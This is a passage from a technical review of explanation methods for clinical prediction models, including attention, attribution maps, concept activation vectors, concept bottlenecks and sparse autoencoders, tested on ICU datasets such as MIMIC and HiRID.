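The methods differ much more clearly in speed. Fan and colleagues estimate that explaining all 137,778 samples in the mortality dataset would take 300 hours with SHAP and 64 hours with LIME. They estimate that integrated gradients is 36% faster than LIME (roughly 41 hours) and that the Chefer method is about 15 times faster than integrated gradients (under three hours). Speed matters more when a hospital wants to check a model across its whole population than when it wants an explanation for a single patient.

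The study supports gradient-weighted attention, not attention rankings in general. Fan and colleagues did not include raw attention weights or the scores that RETAIN and its successors calculate among the six methods, so the results do not support the lists that Kaji and colleagues or Gandin and colleagues produced. The results also do not conflict with Jain and Wallace, who criticized reading weights without regard to their effect on the output. Gradient-weighted attention takes that effect into account, and in this sense it follows Bastings and Filippova's advice to use gradients.

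The method requires an attention layer, so a recurrent network without one must be retrained with the layer added, and the explanation then describes the retrained network rather than the original. Fan and colleagues report that the added layer did not harm accuracy, but in their results StageAttn had a slightly lower AUROC than StageNet for death (0.944 against 0.958) and ketoacidosis (0.845 against 0.860). For ketoacidosis, which is rare in the data, F1 fell from 0.168 to 0.057. The plain transformer did much worse on length of stay (24% accuracy against 59%), and they say this is the likely reason the Chefer method did poorly on that model and task.

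### Patients whose condition changes

Many hospital models update their predictions during a patient's stay, and feature rankings may have to change with them. Yadav and Subbian (2025) examined 14 explanation methods on this kind of task in *Failure Modes of Time Series Interpretability Algorithms for Critical Care Applications*. They used HiRID, an intensive-care dataset with 231 features at five-minute intervals, and predicted every five minutes whether a patient's circulation would fail in the next 12 hours. The model was a small transformer-type network, not an RNN, with an AUROC of 0.972. They plotted the methods' scores for two patients over seven days and judged them by eye.

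The first difficulty is the amount of output. One patient's week has 2,016 time steps and 465,696 cells. Gradient and occlusion methods score every cell for every prediction, which produces about 939 million scores for a single stay. No standard rule exists for combining these scores, and averaging over a day might hide a sudden drop in blood pressure.

The maps also changed sharply between predictions five minutes apart, even though the patient was in circulatory failure throughout. Gradient-based methods, including integrated gradients and a version of SHAP, put nearly all the importance on the current time step, so a doctor would learn little from them about which early signs preceded the failure. Occlusion requires choosing how long a stretch to replace, and nobody knows the right length in advance. Methods that alter one cell at a time produced maps that looked like random noise.

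In the maps from several occlusion-type methods, the scores for a given time often reflected readings taken later. The network had no access to those readings when it made its prediction, so they cannot have influenced it. This shows, without relying on medical judgement, that such scores are unfaithful to the network.

The other findings are harder to interpret. Yadav and Subbian expect a smooth explanation because, reasonably enough, they assume a patient's condition rarely changes in five minutes. But a network can respond abruptly to a new laboratory value, and a faithful map would then change abruptly too. For example, the surgical patient's white cell count arrives at hour 26 and a doctor orders an antibiotic, so her ranking ought to differ from the one at hour 25. Yadav and Subbian did not run removal tests that could show whether abrupt changes came from the explanation method or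 from the network itself.

RETAIN's scores were smoother, but they fell within a narrow range and became high mostly after the circulation had failed. RETAIN is also a separate network, so its scores explain its own predictions and not those of the transformer-type model.

Yadav and Subbian favour methods that learn a mask, a grid of numbers setting how much of each input cell to keep. Training adjusts the mask to keep as few cells as possible while the network still gives the same answer. DynaMask replaces the masked cells with local averages, while ExtremalMask learns the replacements as well as the mask. On both patients, the masks gave smoother scores that rose before the failure began. The smoothness is partly by design, because DynaMask's training rewards it directly. A smooth mask is easier to read, but results from two patients do not show that it is more faithful.

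Yadav and Subbian's poor results for integrated gradients are compatible with the good ones that Fan and colleagues report. Fan and colleagues explained one prediction per sample and scored the explanations by removing inputs, whereas Yadav and Subbian assessed whether a person could follow the explanations over time. A map can identify the right cells for the prediction at 14:05 without helping a doctor understand the previous day. Yadav and Subbian present their work as a guide for people who build and debug models, and leave tests with clinicians to future research.

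## An experiment with predefined concepts: artificial data and kidney injury

Concept testing on recurrent clinical models has had much less scrutiny than attention, which researchers have tested by retraining models a thousand times and swapping their weights. Most of the evidence comes from two experiments that Mincu and colleagues ran when they introduced the method. In one they generated artificial data, so they knew what the scores should look like. In the other they used MIMIC-III, where nobody knows which concepts the network relies on, so readers can judge only whether the results make clinical sense.

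### Artificial data with a known answer

The artificial data consisted of 10,000 series of 100 time steps, each with ten features of random noise. Two hidden concepts each had a 50% chance of appearing in a series, starting at a random step. From then on, the concept added a regular wave to five features and changed its own binary label from 0 to 1. The two concepts affected different features. A three-layer LSTM with 64 units per layer learned to predict both labels at every step. On 1,000 new series, its accuracy was 95.3% and its AUROC was 0.927. Each concept is on for about a quarter of all steps, so always predicting 0 would give an accuracy of about 75%.

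To build the concept activation vectors (CAVs), Mincu and colleagues drew 100 series per concept and used the 25 steps after the switch. Classifiers trained on all these steps were 89% to 93% accurate at telling whether a series contained the concept, and almost as accurate on 500 other series. Classifiers trained on the difference between the first and last steps were 70% to 76% accurate, and half of them were not significant after a correction for multiple comparisons.

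The scores then followed the known truth. On average, the presence score was negative before a concept switched on and jumped to positive when it did. Sensitivity for the first label moved away from zero only for the first concept, and sensitivity for the second label only for the second concept. The sensitivity result is more valuable because it identified which concept mattered for each label. The network had to encode both concepts to predict both labels, so a method that only detected what the network encodes would have flagged both concepts for each label.

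Even so, the test was easy, because each label was identical to its concept at every step, so training forced the network to represent exactly what the researchers later looked for. Hospital records don't label infection hour by hour. The two concepts also occurred independently and shared no features, which rules out the mixing of related concepts that Nicolson and colleagues found in image models. Mincu and colleagues built the CAVs only from series on which the network was already at least 80% accurate, which left out the cases where it had missed the concept. Their code can generate harder data, with shared features or labels that depend on both concepts, but they report results only for the simplest version. The experiment shows that the calculation works when the concepts are clean, but it provides little evidence that it works with 70,770 sparse features from real patients.

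### The kidney model and its four concepts

For the hospital experiment, they used MIMIC-III records of adults and reported 47,296 patients. The dataset's description lists 38,597 adults, so 47,296 may be the number of admissions. The network had three recurrent layers and predicted whether kidney injury of any stage would occur within the next 48 hours. They trained it on 80% of the records, chose its settings on 10% and tested it on the remaining 10%.

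The model's AUROC was 0.798 and its AUPRC was 0.491. AUPRC is roughly the share of alerts that are correct, averaged over alert thresholds. The paper's supplement reports an AUPRC of 0.446 for the same task and describes GRU cells where the main text describes LSTM cells. Anyone repeating the work would need the public code to resolve these discrepancies.

The table summarises the four concepts. The accuracies are for classifiers trained on the last 24 hours before the end point, across the three layers, and guessing would give 50%.

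| Concept | Concept group | Controls | Accuracy | Sensitivity of the predicted risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kidney injury | Normal kidneys, later stage 2 injury | No kidney injury | 76–89% | Positive throughout |
| Anti-inflammatory drugs (NSAIDs) | Normal kidneys, an NSAID, then injury | Normal kidneys, then injury without an NSAID | 60–80% | Small and unclear |
| Antibiotics | As for NSAIDs, with an antibiotic | As for NSAIDs, without an antibiotic | 61–65% | Some influence |
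| Sex | Women who developed injury | Men who developed injury | 49–51% | Not reported |

### Kidney injury as a sanity check

Mincu and colleagues deliberately chose a kidney-injury concept that is almost the same as the event the network predicts, so a method that failed on it could not be trusted on other concepts. They built the concept from 161 hospital stays. The presence score was higher in the concept group than in the controls and rose over the 48 hours before the injury. In one patient, it began to rise about 48 hours before stage 2, which is also when the network's target changes from "no" to "yes". Sensitivity was positive in every sample and at every time they examined.

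The concept passed, and the researchers chose between versions of the CAV by testing them on other patients' complete stays. The classifier trained on the final hour alone recognised only about 30% of the concept group's hours, and the difference version about 40%. They interpreted this as overfitting to the end point and continued with the version trained on all of the last 24 hours.

But they had no hour-by-hour record of when the concept was present, so they labelled every hour of an injured patient's stay as "kidney injury". A woman admitted with a normal creatinine of 0.9 who reaches stage 2 on her fourth day would be labelled as injured from her first hour. The scoring would penalise a classifier for correctly detecting no injury in her first days. Choosing the version that does best over whole stays may therefore favour a vector for something longer-lasting, such as a predisposition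 to later kidney failure. They used the same version for the NSAID and antibiotic concepts.

### Anti-inflammatory drugs

For the NSAID concept, they took the drug list from a US Food and Drug Administration classification and added two older drugs no longer on it. They left out aspirin, also an NSAID, because they would have had to work out doses. Some controls may therefore have taken an NSAID.

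The classifiers reached 80% accuracy in the first layer, 66% in the second and 60% in the third. On other patients, accuracy was about 55% to 65%. The drop from 80% suggests that the first-layer classifier had partly learned to recognise individual patients, each of whom contributed several hours of data.

The presence score was slightly higher two hours before the injury than when patients received the drug. However, controls close to their own injury had similar scores without having received a listed NSAID, so the score was not specific to the drug. Sensitivity showed only a small effect. Mincu and colleagues suggest that the vector may not represent NSAIDs properly or that the network may barely use them, but their data do not show which.

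The plots for single patients are more suggestive. In one, the presence score rose when staff gave the NSAID, and the network raised a false alarm at the same moment. In two patients for whom the network correctly or incorrectly predicted no injury, the score stayed flat or fell. A developer could use a plot like this to investigate why a model raises false alarms after painkillers. The plots are weak evidence about the network in general, because the researchers chose the few patients shown.

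### Antibiotics in place of infection

The antibiotics concept stands in for bacterial infection, and so for sepsis, a known cause of kidney injury. The classifiers' accuracies were 61.0%, 64.8% and 63.4% in the three layers, with AUROCs between 0.69 and 0.73. All were significant at p < 0.001, but the classifiers were wrong on more than a third of examples, so the resulting concept vectors are imprecise. *MiGHT-EHR* (2026) fitted linear classifiers to the activations of a network trained on MIMIC-III visits. Their AUROC was 0.785 for circulatory diseases and 0.604 for injuries and poisonings, the most common group. The AUROCs for antibiotics fall between these two values.

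Presence was higher at the time of kidney injury than when treatment began, and sensitivity indicated that the concept influenced the prediction. In the patient Mincu and colleagues show in detail, the score rose close to the injury and not when the antibiotics started. They take this as a sign that concept scores do not simply detect a drug order. That is reasonable, but another possible explanation is that the vector partly represents how severe the kidney injury is. They required kidney injury in both groups but did not match the groups by its stage, and infected patients may have had worse injuries.

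The main text mentions 18 antimicrobials and the supplement lists 36, including vancomycin, gentamicin, tobramycin, amikacin and colistin. All five can damage the kidneys. A positive sensitivity to "antibiotics" could therefore mean that the network responds to infection, to toxic drugs, or to the severity of illness that led doctors to prescribe antibiotics. Depending on which it is, a doctor would treat the infection, change the drug or do neither.

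### Sex, and what a failed test means

The earlier kidney model, trained on the records of US veterans, reportedly worked less well for women. Mincu and colleagues therefore tested whether their network encoded sex, which was not one of its inputs. They tried three time windows in each of the three layers, and none of the nine classifiers did significantly better than chance. The supplement gives accuracies of 48.9% to 52.0%, while the main text gives 47.3% to 59.1%.

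They also found no striking gap in performance between women (AUROC 0.862) and men (0.845). Both values are well above the 0.798 for all patients, so they probably come from a different selection of patients or hours.

The researchers explicitly do not conclude that the network ignores sex, since a poor choice of patients or hours can also make the concept test fail. Each group contributed 500 hours, or roughly 50 patients if each supplied ten hours, so the test could easily have missed a weak signal. Sex could also affect the prediction through a curved pattern that no flat boundary can detect. The result does make a strong, simple sex signal in the hours before kidney injury unlikely. A hospital worried about fairness would learn more from comparing the model's errors for men and women, as the researchers did, than from a concept test that found nothing.

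### What matching removed and what it left

The comparison between groups depends on how well the controls were chosen. Mincu and colleagues matched them on five variables, including length of stay and death in hospital. Controls without an injury had no time of injury, so the researchers used a randomly chosen hour instead.

Their algorithm minimises the total distance over all pairs, so a patient does not always get the most similar control. Suppose patient P is at a distance of 0.5 from control A and 0.6 from control B, while patient Q is 0.7 from A and 2.0 from B. Pairing P with A leaves Q with B, for a total of 2.5. The algorithm instead pairs P with B and Q with A, for a total of 1.3.

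Matching on length of stay and death is questionable because both come after the infection or the drug and may result from it. If infection keeps people in hospital longer, controls with equally long stays had some other reason to stay, such as a difficult operation. The CAV would then partly separate infections from difficult operations. The matching also did not include baseline kidney function, other drugs or the reason for admission.

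The NSAID and antibiotic comparisons do each draw their examples from a single outcome class. Every patient in them developed kidney injury, and in the last 24 hours before it the correct prediction was "yes" for all of them. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) recommends choosing the examples for a CAV this way in most cases, because otherwise the vector mixes the concept with the outcome's real causes.

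Confounding can make a network appear sensitive to a concept it ignores. Suppose a layer has two activations, one for severe illness and one for infection, and each is 1 when the condition is present and 0 otherwise. The network's risk depends only on the first, so its gradient is (0.5, 0). If 80% of the infected patients are severely ill and only 20% of the controls are, the average difference between the groups is (0.6, 1). Scaled to length 1, this gives a CAV of about (0.51, 0.86). Sensitivity to "infection" is then 0.51 × 0.5 = 0.26, about half the network's true sensitivity to severe illness, although the network ignores infection. A CAV fitted by logistic regression would give less weight to severity if the infection signal were clean, but signals in hospital records seldom are.

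Recent experiments on images found this kind of error. In *ICON decomposition*, Rane, Simnacher and colleagues (2026) trained a skin-cancer classifier on photographs without any microscope-lens artefact, a mark they could add artificially, so the network could not have learned to rely on it. They then measured the mark's importance to the network on photographs in which the mark occurred more and more often with melanoma. As the correlation rose from 0.30 to 0.94, the score from a linear classifier grew until the mark had up to 12% of the total importance. The scores from CAVs stayed high and fluctuated.

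Rane and colleagues propose a method, ICON, that divides the variation in a layer's activations among all the concepts and the outcome at once, and gives shared variation to the strongest contributor. It assigned the mark less than 1% of this variation in the last two layers. Rane and colleagues ran the comparison themselves, on images and brain scans rather than hospital time series, but the mechanism does not depend on the type of data. *Debiasing Concept-based Explanations with Causal Analysis* (2020) presents an earlier remedy, which uses the outcome labels to remove confounding from the concept vectors before using them to explain a prediction.

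Mincu and colleagues acknowledge that they do not know how much of the network's signal a set of concepts covers. ICON would also help with this, because it measures the share that none of the supplied concepts explains. But it would need a value for every concept in every patient, which would be hard to get when concepts are defined by hand-written rules.

### Occlusion and gradients on the same network

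Mincu and colleagues also ranked single features on the test set by occlusion and by gradients, and listed the top 15 for each. They say the lists have little in common apart from serum urea nitrogen and serum creatinine. In the printed lists, however, urea nitrogen appears only under occlusion. Creatinine appears in both, but occlusion ranks the fact that it was measured, while gradients rank its value.

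| Rank | Occlusion | Gradients |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Warming blanket | Nephrocaps (vitamins for kidney patients) |
| 2 | Inhaled nitric oxide dose | Trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole (an antibiotic) |
| 3 | Nitric oxide tank pressure | Type of admission record |
| 4 | Urea nitrogen, measured or not | Creatinine, value |
| 5 | Dialysis through a catheter | Nafcillin (an antibiotic) |

Fourteen of the 15 entries in the occlusion list and 12 of the 15 in the gradient list record only whether something was present. Several concern dialysis, which patients receive when their kidneys have already failed. The rankings count a feature only in the hours when it is present, which probably explains why rare equipment ranks so high. An item that appears in a few very sick patients can have a large average effect even if it doesn't affect most predictions.

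Mincu and colleagues object that creatinine and urea nitrogen are not "actionable". Creatinine defines the label, and urea nitrogen, another waste product, usually rises with it. Both are signs that the kidneys are working poorly, so a doctor who sees them at the top of a list learns nothing about what to change. The objection is sound for these two features but less fair to the gradient list, which also contains furosemide (a drug that increases urine output) and the two antibiotics. A doctor could stop or replace any of these drugs, and all three can affect kidney tests. But the ranking uses absolute values, so it does not show whether the drugs raised or lowered the risk.

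The comparison also puts the single-feature methods at a disadvantage. Mincu and colleagues computed both scores one hour at a time, so they could attribute each prediction only to inputs from that hour. The ketorolac the surgical patient received at hour 12 could not appear in an explanation of her risk at hour 40, even if it still affected the network's prediction. The concept scores use the network's activations, which carry information from earlier hours. Occlusion also replaced numbers with the population average, so an average creatinine value always scored zero. Mincu and colleagues caution that researchers have not extensively studied how the two methods behave on data that are this sparse and mix numbers with yes-or-no entries.

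For the patient given antibiotics, the top-ten feature lists at the time of treatment had no feature in common. The gradient list included vancomycin, heart rate and respiratory rate, which fit an infection. The occlusion list included urine output, potassium chloride and an entry for a neonatal syringe, although the patient was an adult. The concept score had not yet risen, so in this case a single-feature method pointed to infection earlier than the concept test did, at least for a reader who recognizes the pattern in the gradient list.

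This comparison can support only limited conclusions, partly because the experiment did not test attention rankings, the approach that the paper's introduction criticises. Mincu and colleagues also suggest using both types of explanation rather than choosing one, for example by ranking features to find out which measurements moved a patient toward a concept. They ran no removal tests on MIMIC-III, so there is no direct evidence there that either the rankings or the concept scores are faithful.

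### A concept method against attention

The recent paper *Temporal Island Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Clinical Time-Series Models* compares attention with a baseline concept method based on CAVs. The CAV method sorts the activations of individual events, such as one blood-pressure reading, into 50 clusters and treats the centre of each cluster as a CAV. An event's importance is the average sensitivity of its cluster.

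The table gives the average change in the prediction after replacing the top-ranked 10% to 50% of events with the patient's nearest other reading. Higher is better. The figures are averages over three prediction tasks on MIMIC-III and MIMIC-IV.

| Model | CAV clusters | Attention | Integrated gradients | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 0.046 | 0.053 | 0.060 | 0.002 |
| Same, pretrained | 0.026 | 0.019 | 0.051 | 0.003 |
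| HyMaTE | 0.031 | 0.051 | 0.049 | 0.002 |
| BAT | 0.023 | – | 0.031 | 0.006 |
| STraTS | 0.022 | 0.016 | 0.067 | 0.007 |

The clusters did better than attention on two of the four models that allow the comparison, and worse than integrated gradients on all five. When the researchers deleted events instead of replacing them, the clusters did better than integrated gradients on three of the five, once by only 0.001. The clusters were also close to chance at identifying readings that count as severe on the SOFA score, a standard measure of organ failure, with an AUROC between 0.46 and 0.52, against 0.50 for random scores. But their AUPRC was slightly better than random on all five models (0.20 to 0.24, against 0.19).

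These results show that explaining a prediction through CAVs is not automatically more faithful than scoring single inputs. Doctor-defined concepts can't be judged from this evidence, because the clusters have no clinical definition and cover single events rather than developments over a day. In addition, the models are transformers and a hybrid of a transformer with another sequence model, and the method served as a baseline for a competing proposal.

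### Tuning until a concept appears

Mincu and colleagues warn of confirmation bias, which is a real danger here because testing a concept in three windows and three layers gives nine chances to find it. If the nine tests were independent, a meaningless concept would pass at least one at p < 0.05 with a probability of 1 − 0.95⁹, or 37%. The windows and layers overlap, so the real probability is lower, but a researcher can also get more chances by changing the drug list, the matching variables or the sampling of hours.

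Their own practice was mixed. They reported all nine failures for the sex concept, and they reused earlier settings for the antibiotics concept instead of searching again. But they had picked those settings after seeing which worked best on the kidney-injury and NSAID concepts.

*Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* (2026), a review of methods for tissue images, recommends trying several example sets and layers, holding out examples from other sites, and including negative controls, meaning concepts that cannot matter. These checks would also apply to hospital records. In MIMIC-III, a negative control could be having an even record number. If the pipeline found that the network used that concept, something in the pipeline would be wrong.

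### Retraining the network

Mincu and colleagues report concept results for one trained network, so it is unclear whether another training run would give the same concepts. Since 2025, the most closely related evidence has come from electrocardiograms (ECGs), which record the heart's electrical activity.

The early applications were encouraging. *ExECG* (2026) tested four concepts in a network that estimates potassium from an ECG. Only abnormal T waves scored clearly above chance. High potassium typically distorts this part of the trace, and three attribution methods also pointed to it. *Transparent and Robust Artificial Intelligence-Driven Electrocardiogram Model for Left Ventricular Systolic Dysfunction* built nine concept datasets to check whether a model that detects weak heart pumping relies on recognised ECG findings. Agreement with cardiology textbooks makes such results plausible,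 but neither check involved retraining the network.

Jennah, Indjaren and colleagues (2026) did retrain theirs in *Can We Trust Concept-Based ECG Explanations?* Their convolutional network detected atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm, in ten-second windows from 84 recordings, each a day long, with an AUROC of 0.976 on new patients. They tested three concepts (irregular timing between beats, abnormal beats and closeness to a change of rhythm) in three layers, giving nine combinations.

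They first checked for confounding. Irregular timing is part of the definition of atrial fibrillation, so a CAV for irregular timing might simply point toward the diagnosis. They rebuilt every CAV using only windows without atrial fibrillation. Six of the nine results stayed the same. One changed direction, one lost significance and one gained it.

Then they trained the same network from four more random starts and repeated the analysis. In four of the nine combinations, at least one retrained network gave a significant result in the opposite direction. They count three combinations as replicated and two as inconclusive. Their rule requires a replicated result to be significant in all five networks, but one of the three was significant in only four. That leaves two clear replications, for irregular timing and abnormal beats, both in the earliest layer they tested.

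A change in a concept's direction is worse for a doctor than a change in its rank. One network would seem to treat a nearby change of rhythm as a sign of atrial fibrillation, while another of the same design would seem to treat it as a sign against the diagnosis. Jennah and colleagues stress that their five networks on one dataset show that such reversals can happen, but not how often. Like the unstable attention weights, the reversals might be faithful if the networks use the concepts differently. The networks were convolutional and took raw traces instead of hourly records, so nobody yet knows whether a kidney model would behave the same way. Running the NSAID and antibiotic tests on several retrained kidney networks would be an easy way to find out.

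### Checking the effect with larger changes

A positive sensitivity to antibiotics does not show how much the risk would change if the concept were fully present. *TRAIL-UKB* (2026), a study of a transformer trained on disease histories, tests this more directly. The researchers add or subtract a learned direction in the network's activations, in steps scaled to the values it normally takes, and measure how much the prediction changes. They compare 128 people with a given diagnosis to 128 without it, matched on age, calendar year and length of record. They choose the controls without looking at the network's activations or predictions.

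They also edit the inputs, for example by inserting or deleting earlier diagnoses, and rerun the unchanged network. The equivalent for the kidney model would be to remove every antibiotic order and see whether both the presence score and the risk fell. If only the score fell, the network would be encoding the prescriptions without using them to predict risk.

### Assessment by one clinician

One clinician assessed the concepts and the results on MIMIC-III. Mincu and colleagues give no details of the assessment, such as which plots the clinician saw or what would have counted as a failure. Using one assessor also makes it impossible to measure disagreement, and a kidney specialist and an intensive-care doctor might well differ over whether an antibiotic order means the patient has an infection.

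They call for stricter evaluation, in which clinicians would review the records of the NSAID patients to establish whether the drug caused the injury, and examine individual cases to see how reliably the antibiotic score responds. They also propose studying whether concept explanations help doctors decide how to respond to an alert, and whether patients do better as a result.

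## Concepts learned during training or found afterwards

Mincu and colleagues had to define each concept by hand and then check whether the network used it. Designers can instead build the concepts into a network, so that it calculates its prediction from them. In a trained network, an algorithm can search the activations for recurring patterns, which people then name.

### A mortality model that predicts organ failure first

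In *Self-explaining Neural Network with Concept-based Explanations for ICU Mortality Prediction* (2022), Kumar, Yu and colleagues trained an LSTM on MIMIC-IV to predict each hour whether a patient would die within the next 24 hours. Their concepts are the six organ scores that make up SOFA, for the lungs, circulation, liver, blood clotting, kidneys and nervous system. Fixed rules calculate each score, from 0 to 4, from the patient's record, so doctors don't have to label anything. Infection has no ready-made label like this, so Mincu and colleagues used antibiotic orders as a substitute.

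Kumar and colleagues object to post-hoc explanations because, when one looks wrong, it is hard to tell whether the model or the explanation method made the mistake. Their network makes its own explanation in five steps:

1. A recurrent network called BRITS fills in the missing values among 87 hourly measurements.
2. Three LSTM layers read the completed record, and the network adds 24 fixed features, such as age and admission diagnosis, to their activations.
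3. One set of layers predicts the highest score that each organ will reach in the next 24 hours, rescaled to run from 0 to 1.
4. A separate set of layers gives each organ a relevance score, also between 0 and 1.
5. The network multiplies each organ score $s_j$ by its relevance $r_j$, adds up the products and applies σ:

$$\hat{y} = \sigma\Big(\sum_{j=1}^{6} r_j \, s_j\Big)$$

All the parts train together, and errors in the organ scores get ten times the weight of errors in predicting death.

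Suppose that at hour 40 the network predicts that the surgical patient's creatinine will reach 1.3 mg/dL at hour 48 and gives the other three organs scores of 0. That creatinine level earns one SOFA point out of four, or 0.25.

| Organ | Predicted score | Relevance | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kidneys | 0.25 | 0.8 | 0.20 |
| Lungs | 0.50 | 0.6 | 0.30 |
| Liver | 0 | 0.9 | 0 |

The liver has the highest relevance but adds nothing to her risk, because its predicted score is 0. A doctor would therefore need to read the relevance and the score together. Kumar and colleagues plot one patient's history, with shading that shows only the relevance.

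The sum is 0.50, which gives a risk of 62%. Neither factor can be negative, so the formula as printed can never give a risk below 50%, yet only 8.9% of the patients died. The real network presumably subtracts a constant that the published equation omits.

A more serious weakness is that the relevance scores come from all the activations. Another patient with the same organ scores might have a relevance of 0.2 for the kidneys and 0.1 for the lungs, which would lower the sum from 0.50 to 0.10. The difference would come entirely from the relevance scores, and the explanation wouldn't show whether age, an infection or a drug had caused it. RETAIN has the same gap, since its contribution formula doesn't explain where the attention weights come from.

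Kumar and colleagues tested the network on stays of more than 48 hours, using 22,944 admissions in all. Its AUROC was 0.909, against 0.922 for the same network without the concepts, and the difference was not significant (p = 0.676). The reported AUPRCs conflict. They are 0.224 and 0.227 for the two networks in the text, but 0.348 with the concepts and 0.406 without them in the legend of the plotted curves. If the legend is right, the concepts lowered the AUPRC by about a seventh, and the claim that they do not affect performance is too strong.

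BRITS also reads the record in both directions, so a value it fills in at hour 20 can depend on a measurement from hour 26. Kumar and colleagues don't describe a step that prevents this, so later measurements may have raised the scores of both networks.

The evidence for the explanations themselves is thin. Kumar and colleagues plot predicted against actual organ scores and describe the agreement as relatively good. For a patient who died 80 hours after admission, the liver had the highest relevance until about hour 20, followed by the kidneys. The lungs and nervous system gained relevance as the predicted risk rose. Kumar and colleagues define a good explanation as one that experts find understandable, useful and plausible, but report no clinician ratings and no removal test.

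The concepts also don't identify causes. A kidney score of 0.25 indicates that the surgical patient's creatinine is likely to rise, but it does not point to possible causes such as ketorolac or infection. This is close to the kind of explanation that Mincu and colleagues found unhelpful. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that SOFA does not account for chronic illness and that its markers can mislead. For instance, bilirubin can rise because of gallbladder trouble rather than liver failure.

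### Concept bottlenecks and incomplete concepts

A strict *concept bottleneck model* lets nothing bypass the concepts. One part of the network, *g*, predicts the concepts from the record, and another part, *f*, predicts the outcome from the concepts alone. When the two parts train together, they minimise a combined error, in which $c_j$ is the true value of concept *j* and λ sets how much accuracy on the concepts counts:

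$$L = L_Y\big(f(g(x)),\, y\big) + \lambda \sum_j L_C\big(g_j(x),\, c_j\big)$$

The main gain is that a doctor can correct a concept and see the prediction change. If the network wrongly predicts severe kidney failure because of a mistyped creatinine value, the doctor can lower the kidney score and *f* will recalculate the risk. No further test is needed to show that the prediction depends on the concepts, because *f* has no other input.

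The concept values can still encode information beyond the concepts themselves, which researchers call concept leakage. Suppose the true kidney score is 0.5 for a group of patients. Joint training could lead *g* to output 0.51 for those likely to die and 0.49 for the others. Both values are almost correct, but *f* can use the difference to predict death.

A short list of concepts can also leave out information needed for a diagnosis, as Narain, Majumdar and colleagues (2025) found in *Improving ARDS Diagnosis Through Context-Aware Concept Bottleneck Models*. Acute respiratory distress syndrome (ARDS) is a severe form of lung failure that doctors recognise partly from chest images and by ruling out heart failure. An expert reviewed the records of 1,953 patients in MIMIC-IV with poor oxygen levels and found ARDS in 1,030. The basic bottleneck had 12 concepts based on SOFA and two on existing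 lung disease, none of which shows whether both lungs look abnormal on an X-ray or whether the heart is failing. Its scores rose by 10% to 20% when Narain and colleagues added such concepts, which a language model had extracted from clinical notes.

They argue that the notes also reduce leakage because doctors wrote them independently of the labels, but this is doubtful because the expert read free-text notes, radiology reports and heart scans before assigning each label. One of the added concepts is the language model's assessment, based on the discharge summary, of whether the patient had ARDS, so part of the gain probably comes from leakage.

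Their test of corrections has a similar weakness. The basic bottleneck wrongly diagnosed ARDS in 46 patients. Replacing a few concepts with their true values fixed 40 of these errors, but so did replacing them with the average across patients, which contains no information about the individual patient. Narain and colleagues edited concepts only for patients whom the model had misclassified, so any edit that moved the prediction far enough counted as a correction. Clinicians don't know in advance which predictions are wrong, so a fair test would also count the correct predictions that the edits make wrong.

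Their inputs were summaries of whole stays, such as the worst value of a laboratory test, not hourly series. *TRACE* (2026), which applies a bottleneck to repeated brain-tumour scans, describes concept models for data that change over time as an emerging direction. The examples it gives are models for recognising human activities and classifying video.

### Organ components in a sepsis model

Ou and Li (2026), in *SepsisLens*, use concepts for hourly intensive-care data, although their model is not a strict bottleneck. It predicts whether sepsis will begin within 3, 6 or 12 hours from 31 variables. Instead of mixing the variables at every hour as an LSTM does, it follows each one separately with a shared sequence model that carries a memory forward. At the end it gives each variable a positive or negative component, adds up the components within six organ groups, and adds a correction *ρ*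 calculated from all the variables together:

$$\text{log-odds of sepsis} = \sum_{o=1}^{6} c_o + a\,\rho$$

Ou and Li also train each organ component $c_o$ to match a label for failure of that organ, which they calculate from SOFA.

On MIMIC-IV the model predicted sepsis within six hours with an AUROC of 0.939, compared with 0.904 for an LSTM and 0.802 for RETAIN. The practical gain was smaller. With thresholds set to catch at least 90% of sepsis cases, the model raised alerts in 6.8% of hours for patients without sepsis, compared with 7.2% for GRU-D and 8.2% for the LSTM.

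Ou and Li then removed the organ labels from training. The AUROC for sepsis hardly changed (0.940), but the organ components' AUROC for identifying organ failure fell from 0.940 to 0.567, which is close to guessing. A model can therefore predict sepsis very well even if its component called "kidneys" has little to do with kidney failure. A version that mixed the variables early and had no separate components predicted sepsis about as well (0.944), so the separate components had little effect on accuracy.

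The design uses each organ component to estimate both the chance of that organ failing and the risk of sepsis. If the kidney component is 2, the model estimates an 88% chance of kidney failure, because σ(2) is 0.88. The same value also multiplies the odds of sepsis by about seven. For a patient with long-standing kidney failure and no infection, the other components or the correction must cancel that increase. The reported results do not include the average share of the risk that comes from the correction, so it is unclear how much of a prediction the organ components explain.

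They also ran a removal test at the first correct alert for each patient. Treating the five variables with the highest components as never measured cancelled 95.6% of the alerts, compared with 84.3% for five random variables. The difference was clearer when they removed a single variable, which cancelled 59.3% of the alerts for the top variable, 36.4% for a random one and 18.0% for the lowest. The ranking of variables is somewhat faithful, but the test did not cover the organ groups themselves.

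### The cost of a new model

Building concepts into a network means training a new one. A hospital that has already tested its kidney model would have to test the replacement from the beginning, and the explanations would apply only to the replacement, as with an added attention layer. The training data also need a value for every concept. Rules can calculate SOFA, but someone would have to review records to label dehydration or drug toxicity. *TRACE* adds that standard bottlenecks can require larger datasets.

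A hospital willing to train a new model may not need a neural network. *Learning Predictive and Interpretable Timeseries Summaries from ICU Data* (2021) applies logistic regression to summaries that a doctor can check against the chart, such as the share of a patient's readings above a critical threshold. For the surgical patient, that could be the share of heart-rate readings above 100.

### Dictionaries learned from a frozen network

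Researchers can use a *sparse autoencoder* to look for concepts in an existing network without changing its weights. The autoencoder is a small network that learns to rebuild the original network's activations from a dictionary of patterns, using only a few patterns at a time. Each dictionary entry is a direction in the activations, like a concept activation vector, but nobody chooses it beforehand. Researchers hope that each rarely active entry will stand for something a person can recognise.

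Sainsbury, Dong and Karwath (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoder Decomposition of Clinical Sequence Model Representations*, applied sparse autoencoders to a transformer that predicts the next event in a patient's record. Their dictionaries had 3,072 entries, of which 16 were active at a time. In the first layer, almost half the entries responded to a single type of event. By the seventh, the average entry responded to about 30 types. One of these later entries combined high troponin, a sign of heart damage, with a high white cell count, and another combined three kinds of sedative.

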